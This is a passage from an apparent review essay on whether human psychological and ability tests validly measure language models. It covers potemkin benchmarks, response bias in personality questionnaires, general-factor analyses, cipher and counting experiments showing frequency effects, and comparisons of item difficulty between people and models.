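By far the highest figure is for generating examples in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every task. Each model got one attempt at each concept. But these tasks require much more than knowing a definition. One task is to construct a game in which a player's best plan is to choose the first of two actions with a stated probability, such as 0.3. This requires working backwards to find payoffs for the other player that make both of that player's actions equally good when the first player follows the plan. Many students who could define the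 concept would probably fail too, at least without pencil and paper.

The models' classification was worst for the biases, where the right answers are most debatable. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone. Three psychologists decided by majority vote whether he showed "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own.

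If psychologists judge such posts correctly 85% of the time, independently of one another, a fourth psychologist as accurate as the other three would disagree with the majority's label about 19% of the time. On the benchmark's doubled scale, that is a potemkin rate of 0.39. The models averaged 0.69, so debatable labels may explain a large part of their errors, though probably not all.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results point the same way. The psychologists found no mistakes when it wrote examples of biases to order or edited posts to add or remove one. These tasks were not trivial, since each written example had to show two biases and avoid a third. Yet it misclassified 31% of the Reddit posts. It seems at least as likely that the posts were ambiguous as that the model can use a concept but not recognise it. The zero error rates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that potemkins are ubiquitous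 across models, concepts and domains.

The psychologists also had to make some delicate judgments in the editing tasks. In one post, a woman complains about her boyfriend's long rant against an actress, and the model had to add a line making it obvious that she was *not* being cynical about his motives. It wrote, "Maybe he's just having a bad day, and it's not that deep," and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is good enough.

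The models misclassified 27% of the examples of literary techniques and 21% of the examples of games. These are the most reliable figures, because half of the examples were true instances and half were false, and the answers are mostly clear. It would be surprising if people who had just given a correct definition did as badly, but nobody has checked.

Researchers could run the missing comparison without much difficulty by asking people to define the concepts and giving the same examples to those who define them correctly. They would need to choose the people carefully, since economics students and passers-by would produce very different results for Pareto optimality. Human scores are also not automatically reliable. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and found shortcomings in how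 researchers had collected them.

### Later models

All nine models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either test on models from 2026. The closest to an update is GPT-5's result on SimpleToM, which showed a similar gap between stating a fact and using it. But SimpleToM tests one kind of story, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the general claim that the puzzling, unhumanlike failures of language models "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". This may well be true, but failures can persist while becoming much rarer. Only repeated measurements would show whether this has happened with potemkins.

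Some newer research on concepts includes data from people. In a property-generation study, people list what comes to mind about a word, and coders sort their answers into types. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such studies of abstract concepts with language models. The models relied too heavily on verbal associations, while people drew more on experience, and even the best model remained far from the human results. Larger models did not appear to do better. The two original studies used different words, coding schemes and participants, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one experiment's design. It is evidence that models and people connect abstract words to different things, but it doesn't show that models apply the words wrongly, since someone might associate "justice" mainly with other words and still recognise an unjust decision.

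Repeating the potemkin benchmark would be fairly easy, because the data are public and a program can score the classification questions and all the game-theory tasks. The results would be harder to interpret than in 2025, though. The researchers took poems from competitions held after the tested models' training data ended, but a model from 2026 may have seen those poems, along with the benchmark and its answers, so a fair repeat would need new examples.

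## Questionnaires and ability batteries whose scores mean different things in people and models

Keystone sets suit concepts that a test-taker either understands or doesn't. Personality and intelligence come in degrees, so psychologists instead check tests of them with a statistical model of how a trait affects each answer.

### The same score in two groups

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the latest version of their argument against giving machines human tests, write the model in its simplest form:

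item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The item "I feel comfortable around people" belongs to a scale for extraversion. Its intercept is the score we expect from someone of average extraversion. The loading is how strongly the score rises with extraversion, and the noise is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread question.

Measurement invariance requires that test takers with the same level of the trait give each answer equally often, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the answers, ξ the trait, g the group and F the distribution of answers. One group may still be more extraverted than the other on average, but the intercept, loading and amount of noise must be the same in both. Psychologists also use weaker versions, such as one that requires only equal loadings.

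Suppose the item's loading is 0.8 in people and 0.1 in language models (both numbers are invented). We measure scores and traits in standard deviations from each group's average and assume they follow a bell curve. A person and a model both score two standard deviations above average.

| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of the variation in scores due to the trait (loading squared) | 64% | 1% |
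| Best estimate of the trait (loading × score) | 1.6 above average | 0.2 above average |
| Probability that the trait is above average | 99.6% | 58% |

The person is almost certainly extraverted. For the model, the same score is only slightly more informative than a coin toss.

A longer test can make up for low loadings if the noise in each answer is independent, because the noise then averages out. But matching one item with a loading of 0.8 would take about 176 items with a loading of 0.1. Averaging doesn't help if the answers share some other cause, such as a habit of choosing "agree".

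Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, but 0.25 in 100 sets of answers from GPT-4. The trait therefore explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The estimate for GPT-4 is rough. It also comes from one model answering repeatedly, and nobody would expect the usual personality traits to emerge from 100 sets of answers by one person. Comparisons between many different models avoid that problem.

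### Agreeing with opposites

Many questionnaires include *reverse-keyed* items, where agreement indicates a low level of the trait. "I worry about things" is an ordinary item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. If someone agrees strongly with both, their answers reflect how they fill in questionnaires more than how anxious they are.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality test online. It measured each taker's tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, on a scale from 0 (no such tendency) to 4 (strong agreement with everything). People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was unusually high but well within the human range, above those of 89% of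 people.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Their measurement model adds a term for *response bias*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. With answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the trait is 3 plus half the difference between the ordinary and reverse-keyed answers, and the bias is the average of the two minus 3. For invented respondents who each answer two items, this gives:

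| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

If agreeing with an item always indicated anxiety, a respondent who agreed with everything would score as high as an anxious person. If half the items were reverse-worded, so that agreeing indicated calm, the same respondent would score in the middle of the scale. People's average scores are also roughly in the middle. In one human sample that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. A model whose answers don't depend on the questions can therefore have an average score that looks human.

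People who agree with ordinary items tend to disagree with reverse-keyed ones. For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found that agreement with the two kinds of item had a correlation of −0.82 in people but +0.68 across models. Under their measurement model, response bias accounts for a share of the variation between respondents equal to one plus this correlation, divided by two, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the range for models only to 78% to 87%.

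These percentages describe differences *between* models. If training had made every model equally agreeable, even a small response bias would explain all the remaining differences in agreeableness scores. But the models mostly scored near the middle of every trait scale, as test takers do when they pay little attention to the content.

Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the bias is probably not just an eagerness to please. It also affected choices between lotteries. The riskier option was sometimes A and sometimes B, and some models' choices depended more on the letter than on the risk. On average, the bias was larger for the questionnaires and tasks about risk than for those about personality.

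Response bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Psychologists often measure how well a test's items agree with one another using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, and consider values near 1 excellent. The models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but on balanced scales the agreement between items fell to about zero. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models looked less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people.

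More capable models were less biased. The ten commercial models had about half the average bias of the 46 that anyone can download. The commercial models' typical bias was no larger than a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The gap between models and people may be closing, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

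### Missing factors

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the 60 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire form five such groups, one for each trait. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 different characters, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. No model's answers formed these five groups, although GPT-4's came closest.

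*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) found something similar with a questionnaire for six traits. In a sample of 365 people in the UK, the items mostly grouped as expected, with one extra factor. Fitting the expected six factors to the models' answers produced impossible values for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. But these were again repeated answers from single models, both now old.

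In models, a different structure may replace the human one. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from empathy to mindfulness. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. Models at one end of this dimension tended to claim feelings and bodily sensations more readily and to give socially desirable answers less readily.

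The content of the items has some influence on models' answers. Models that agreed more with items about emotional overwhelm tended to agree less with items about impulsivity and loneliness, whereas a pure habit of agreeing would push every item the same way. But this influence may have little to do with empathy or mindfulness. If two models differ on an empathy scale, one may simply be more willing to say that it feels anything. That explanation is incomplete, because human ratings of what the items were about accounted for only 22% of the variation in how items related to the shared dimension.

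### One general factor

Response bias is a smaller problem for tests with right answers. A model that always chose option B would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so such a habit can't explain the 97% that models scored on the Japanese medical exam. The difficulty with ability tests is inferring from a score what a model can do beyond what was tested.

Bringsjord and Schimanski's hopes for "Psychometric AI" depended partly on whether machines' results on different tests would correlate, as people's do. Language models' results do correlate. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. It might be called general intelligence, because psychologists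 find a similar general factor in people's test scores.

A general factor can also appear because test-takers differ in something that affects every score, such as age. In a group of children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase with age. Language models differ enormously in size and amount of training data, and increasing either improves almost every score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the factors researchers extract from benchmarks are often proxies for model size. When its statistical model accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting ability estimates also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the analysis better than an existing method's estimates did.

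Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that MMLU, the collection of exam questions behind the automatic potemkin test, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's overall score a good deal, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more generally intelligent.

### CogBattery

To find out whether abilities are organised differently in people and models, researchers need to give both several of the same tests. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this in *CogBattery*. They adapted 13 psychological tasks to text, gave them to 54 models that anyone can download, and compared the results with human data from earlier studies.

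The tasks belong to five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. If working memory is a real ability, results on two working-memory tasks should correlate more strongly with each other than with results on other tasks. Among 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, correlations between tasks in the same group were on average 0.158 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups. For models, the difference was −0.022, so their results did not show the human grouping.

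However, the difference between people and models, 0.180, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.102 to 0.371, so the true difference could be large, zero, or slightly in the other direction. Another 409 people had taken three of the tasks. In that comparison, some methods of scoring one task gave a clear difference between people and models, and another did not.

Comparing errors is more informative. In one task, the taker sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one two places earlier. In the Stroop task, the taker names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The text version gives the ink colour as a label. In a third task, the taker responds to one colour and holds back for another.

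| Type of error | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a match for an ordinary letter that doesn't match | 7% | 33% | 42% |
| Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Responds when it should hold back | 21% | 25% | 0% |

The largest models were close to people on the Stroop task, did better at holding back responses, and were no better than the other models at matching letters. The 42% figure is very uncertain because there were only nine of these models, but size plainly doesn't make models more human in every respect.

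Some of the results resemble the response bias in questionnaires. After classifying a string of letters, test-takers bet one or two sweets on being right, which was meant to show how confident they were. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models still chose the same letter at least 90% of the time.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody gave the text versions to people. Any difference between people and models may therefore come partly from the adaptation. In the matching task, for instance, models could see earlier letters throughout, while people had to remember them. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

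### Three tests for brain function

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh did test people, though very few, on both versions of some tasks. Their battery adapts three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions: picture matrices like Raven's, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Ten models took the tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took each text version of the matrices.

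People struggled with the text versions of the matrices, which replace pictures with strings of symbols. They got 43% right when choosing among eight answers, while people in an earlier study got 81% right on the picture version. Models generally did better with text. If an examiner switched from pictures to text but kept the old human norms, people's scores would fall and many models' scores would rise, even though the reasoning of both was unchanged. Measurement invariance rules out this kind of shift in the intercept.

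The search test also seems to measure different things in people and models. People found it fairly easy and typically scored nearly perfectly once they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty had been remembering them. Models always had a record of their moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 in one picture condition and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, so reading the picture was a large part of its difficulty.

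Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on roughly the same parts of the battery as people did. For the other eight models, the order of difficulty was unrelated to or negatively correlated with the human order. Because the sample of people was so small, this is only weak evidence that the strongest models are becoming more like people in this respect.

The evidence is therefore weaker for abilities than for questionnaires. For personality scales, researchers have compared dozens of models with thousands of people on the same items, and the relation between ordinary and reverse-keyed answers had opposite signs in the two groups. For abilities, the interval for the most direct comparison of structure includes zero, and the new human samples are tiny. No study here compares the loadings of an ability test's items in people and in models. Measurement invariance is unproven for these tests, so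 it shouldn't be assumed, but nobody has shown that it fails in general.

### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They would begin by finding out how models differ from one another. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, while some trait that no person has might matter a great deal. Researchers would then write items for the new traits, calibrate them on models and check that the scores predict how models behave. These researchers would have some advantages over psychologists, since they can ask a model the same question repeatedly without it remembering, or control what it learned beforehand.

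The researchers also argue that misleading scores do harm. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, but offer no evidence that the lawyers trusted the AI because of its exam results.

One objection is that human tests often lack measurement invariance among people. Peereboom and colleagues note that a questionnaire's structure regularly differs between human samples, for example because of culture, and the expected six factors fitted their own human sample only moderately well. The Big Five questionnaire that Sühr, Samadi and colleagues used also fits people badly in its simplest form, but it reaches or nearly reaches the usual standard once the analysis includes people's general tendency to agree. Psychologists usually respond to such problems by correcting the test or limiting the comparisons they make with it, rather than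 abandoning it.

This is a fair point against demanding perfect invariance, but it is a weaker defense of personality scores for models, where response bias is much larger. Correcting for the bias works well when it accounts for a tenth of the differences between takers, but leaves little to measure when it accounts for more than four fifths. Meyer and colleagues think reversing the answer scale on half of the items may be a partial remedy, but nobody has tested this.

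A stronger objection is that a score can be useful without measuring a human trait, just as a household's postcode helps predict its income without measuring it. Across the ten models Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on their battery correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven ordinary benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be from about 0.5 to 0.97, but it is probably substantial.

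The same study also shows why predicting performance is not enough to identify the ability a test measures. The researchers paired each of the three tests with a benchmark that should require the same ability. The picture matrices correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had scores on both. The other two pairs had weak or moderate correlations that could have been due to chance. So the battery as a whole predicted general performance better than two of its tests predicted performance on the abilities they were named after.

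Evidence that a test score predicts how a model will perform also has to come from studies of models. In Bean and colleagues' study, models' medical exam scores did little to predict how well people did with a model's help. Questionnaires seem even less predictive, since Meyer and colleagues cite research finding that models' descriptions of their own personality correlated only weakly with their behaviour.

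Many people want to know whether a machine does a task better than they do, and a ban on human tests would also make that harder to find out, because the comparison requires giving both the same task. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be valuable, so their position is milder than their title suggests. Their objection to inferring human traits from the scores is convincing for personality questionnaires. But a correct answer to a legal question is correct whoever gives it, so for ability tests the objection is a warning about how far to generalise.

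Calibrating tests made for AI would also require a norm population of machines, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo said does not exist. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues mention a public ranking of about 4,500 models, but many are variations on a few originals, so the number of independent test-takers is much smaller. New models appear so quickly that norms based on this year's models could be out of date next year.

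## Tests designed around how the model works

Norms based on this year's models may not fit next year's, but developers first train almost all language models to predict the next word in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to predict which questions GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would get wrong.

### One way to be right, many ways to be wrong

McCoy and colleagues argue that a test made for people can make a model look more human than it is. Many questions have one right answer but many wrong ones, so mistakes reveal more about how an answer was reached. Everyone who multiplies 7 by 8 correctly gets 56, whatever method they use, but a child who answers 15 has added the numbers, and one who answers 54 has probably misremembered the table.

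Examiners write questions to catch mistakes that people make. A model that makes those mistakes will lose marks, but the exam may have no question that exposes a mistake only models make. In that case, the result doesn't show how the model differs from people, a weakness that keystone sets share.

Asking whether a model is humanlike also risks bias. Most models resemble people in some ways and not in others, so researchers can usually find evidence for the answer they prefer. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in machine vision research, where using humans as the reference point can affect how researchers interpret their results.

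McCoy and colleagues recommend describing the model before comparing it with people. They start from the problem the model was trained to solve, as biologists start from the problems an animal evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only this could correctly predict that nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory.

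### Why a model should prefer common answers

A system that learned to predict text should favour common phrases, even when the only right answer is an uncommon one. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends with "a bridge of their bjy". The last word is "owl", but "own" would be far more common there.

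Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible decoding:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the input is the coded text and the output is the decoded text. The first factor on the right is how well the decoding fits the code, and the second is how common the decoded text is in general. For a perfect decoder, "own" doesn't fit the code at all, so its frequency makes no difference. A decoder that is slightly unsure of the last letter has to weigh both factors. The table assumes that "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" in this position, an invented figure.

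| Certainty, from the code alone, that the word is "owl" and not "own" | Probability of "owl" after allowing for how common each word is |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

A little uncertainty is enough to make the common word the more probable answer. A better decoder makes this mistake less often, but only an extremely reliable one avoids it entirely. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training should make models behave somewhat as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

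The researchers also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complicated, because the training data contain more examples of the common ones.

### Ciphers, sorting and counting

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common of the 25 possible Caesar cipher shifts in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from news articles. It decoded at least half of them correctly with each of these three shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other.

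The researchers found similar gaps between common and rare versions of other tasks.

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

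The common calculation in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A control experiment with numbers suggests that sorting in reverse is not inherently harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

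To test how the answer itself affected accuracy, the researchers kept the cipher's shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

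Even in counting, GPT-4 was more accurate when the right answer was a common number. It correctly counted 30 letters in one list, but also answered 30 when there were 29. Across lists of 1 to 100 words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the right number appears in web text (0.84) than with the size of the number (0.70). McCoy and colleagues also tested numbers that are at least twice as common as their near neighbours. GPT-4 counted to these much more accurately than to the neighbours, although the lists were equally long on average.

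McCoy and colleagues mostly asked the models for an immediate answer. Instructions to work step by step raised GPT-4's scores at decoding shift ciphers, but it still did better with familiar shifts. The researchers conclude that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them.

### Reasoning models and later ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments with the reasoning model o1-preview. The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1-preview was right 92% of the time when the answers were the most likely sentences and 47% of the time when they were the least likely.

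o1-preview did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but its scores were so high that there was little room for a gap. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to sort began with "i", o1-preview again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded text with letters shifted by 12 or 13 places about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse with 12 when the answer was not.

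The length of a model's reasoning can differ between two tasks even when its scores are nearly the same. OpenAI does not show users o1's reasoning, but it reports how many tokens, or pieces of text, the reasoning contains. o1-preview scored 100% at joining first letters and 99.9% at joining second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

Two newer studies also used ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that most models decoded the first character of a text more accurately than the third. GPT-4o was equally accurate at each position only when the shift was 3 and the text consisted of English words, so it may have memorised how common words look in Caesar's cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating better instructions for models. The instructions helped most with the rare shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do at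 the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini with little reasoning.

So the effect persisted after the first reasoning models, though in a weaker form. We can't tell from either study how the leading models of 2026 would do, and a model that can run a short program could avoid the problem entirely.

### Errors on easy questions

People usually have to guess when to trust a model, and it is natural to assume that it will get easy questions right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families, using addition problems, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as rearranging a timetable.

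The researchers needed to know how hard people expect each item to be, so they counted the carried digits in additions and the letters in anagrams. They then used a survey to convert these counts to the percentage of people expected to fail.

Models generally failed more often on the items that people expect to be difficult, but they also failed on some of the easiest ones. No Llama model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. The only near-exception was GPT-4, which got almost all of the easiest science questions right.

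Two changes in the models help explain why there was no safe range. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Developers had also trained newer models to be more forthcoming, and these more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible, whereas early models often gave no usable answer.

McCoy's results suggest a further reason. If the frequency of an answer affects how hard it is for a model, a measure based on letters or carried digits will miss part of the difficulty. For example, a short anagram might still be hard if its solution is unusual. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did not test this explanation in their main comparison.

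Requiring a difficulty range with no errors is stricter than what people expect of one another. On the researchers' scale, the anagram "efe" has a difficulty of 18 and the sum of 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, so people expected many failures on both, and an error on either isn't in itself a non-human failure. The standard may still be reasonable for software, because users won't check answers to questions they consider easy. They can't rely on the model for a warning either. After GPT-4 failed 15 counting, word-swapping and cipher problems, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, and it rated them all 1.

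All 32 models in the *Nature* study date from 2023 or earlier, so its failure rates are out of date. Apart from failure rates, researchers have tested newer models to measure how well the order of difficulty for models matches the order for people.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, the word-puzzle study in which models kept missing "data" and "toon", compares the models' results with those of 10,000 people per puzzle. The correlation between how hard people found a word and how often a model missed it was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku. Even at 0.42, human difficulty accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the model's misses.

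Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with human test-takers on multiple-choice questions. The models' answers matched people's better in reading comprehension than in history and economics, but the correlations were generally not very strong. *HUME* (2025) compared scores on whole tasks instead of single questions, and found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores over 19 combinations of task and language. This is moderate agreement from a small sample, and a task can be equally hard for people and models even if they get different questions wrong.

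The same features of a problem can make it hard for both people and models. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that both reason worse when a logic problem is abstract or its content conflicts with their expectations about the world. This held across different models and prompts, although error patterns differed on the more complex problems.

Models can make different mistakes from people, and they can also misjudge what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate how hard test questions were for students. GPT-5's estimates correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so their errors were partly systematic.

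Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They had results from 536 pupils on 15 fraction subtraction problems. They first told each model simply to predict a typical pupil's answers. The order of difficulty in the predictions from Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning correlated at 0.24 with the order for real pupils.

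The researchers then described particular pupils to the model by telling it which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each pupil had. The correlation rose to 0.86 with random combinations of skills, and to 0.90 when the combinations occurred in the same proportions as among the real pupils.

These results are for the model that improved most, and the real proportions came from the same pupils whose results the model was trying to match. But the random combinations didn't use that information, and 0.86 is high. It shows that Gemini could work out which problems a pupil who lacked a given skill would fail, but not that Gemini itself finds those problems hard.

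The order of difficulty is also hard to measure for strong models, because they make few mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite research in which strong models scored as well as the top 1% to 5% of American pupils. If a model gets only two questions wrong on a test, there is hardly any order of difficulty to compare, and chance has a large effect on which two it misses. Low correlations for strong models are therefore weak evidence that their mistakes are strange.

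Combining many models avoids this problem. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions from the answers of 1,000 models. When they split the models at random into two halves, the estimates from each half agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), though many of the models are close relatives, which makes agreement easier. The complexity of the wording explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty, so it is little help in predicting which questions models will get wrong. Comparing the models' order of difficulty with people's would require human results on the same questions.

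### Lessons from infants and animals

Knowing how developers trained a model helps researchers decide where to look for failures. They then need to find out what caused a success or failure, but the test-taker's own explanation may be unreliable. Psychologists who study infants and animals work without any explanation from their subjects. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell takes up a suggestion by the developmental psychologist Michael Frank that researchers use the methods of infant research on language models.

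Her main example, besides Clever Hans, is a 2007 experiment. Infants watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up, and in another a square pushed it down. Offered both shapes, almost all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers had already ruled out some other explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and concluded that infants prefer helpful characters.

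In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, but not when the square pushed it down. They repeated the experiment with the bounce in different places. Infants tended to choose whichever character appeared in the scene with the bounce, and had no preference when both scenes had one. The first group replied in 2015 that the changes might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories ran the original comparison with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

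On an AI benchmark, the 2007 result would probably have counted as a high score for social understanding. Mitchell argues that the field found the error because researchers kept looking for other explanations and were willing to repeat one another's work. She complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss such work as lacking novelty.

Infant research also shows why failing a test may not mean lacking the ability. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists have argued that infants do know this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. Psychologists call the underlying ability *competence* and what the test-taker does *performance*.

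Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Frank that found the same gap in small language models. The models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge which were grammatical. Answering a question about grammar placed an extra demand on the models, much as lifting a cloth does on an infant.

Mitchell also recommends studying the mechanism behind an answer and examining mistakes as closely as successes. She and her colleagues did both with the ConceptARC puzzles by asking models for their rules. She cites McCoy's experiments as an example of learning from errors, because they connect seemingly arbitrary mistakes to the models' training.

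### Is the comparison fair?

People also fail in conditions that don't suit them. Matrix puzzles became much harder for people when symbols replaced the pictures. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should allow for this before concluding that people and machines differ. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument, a difference in performance may reflect how researchers gave each side the task rather than a difference in competence.

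A recent dispute about reading comprehension shows how much test conditions can matter. Dentella and colleagues reported in 2024 that people scored about 90% on a set of short reading questions and that language models did worse. In one question, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both of them. The test-taker is asked whether anyone kissed Mary, and the correct answer is "no".

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statements and the question together and got 85% right. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, and got 73% right. GPT-4 and Falcon, two of the models in the original study, scored between the two groups. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat both groups.

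Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison in which people can't reread, because listeners can't replay speech. This is a reasonable way to study how people normally understand language, but it gives an advantage to the models, which, as the researchers acknowledge, have access to the whole text while they answer. If the aim is to compare people and models under the same conditions, people should be able to reread too. GPT-4's apparent victory therefore depends on the debatable choice not to let people reread, but GPT-5's doesn't.

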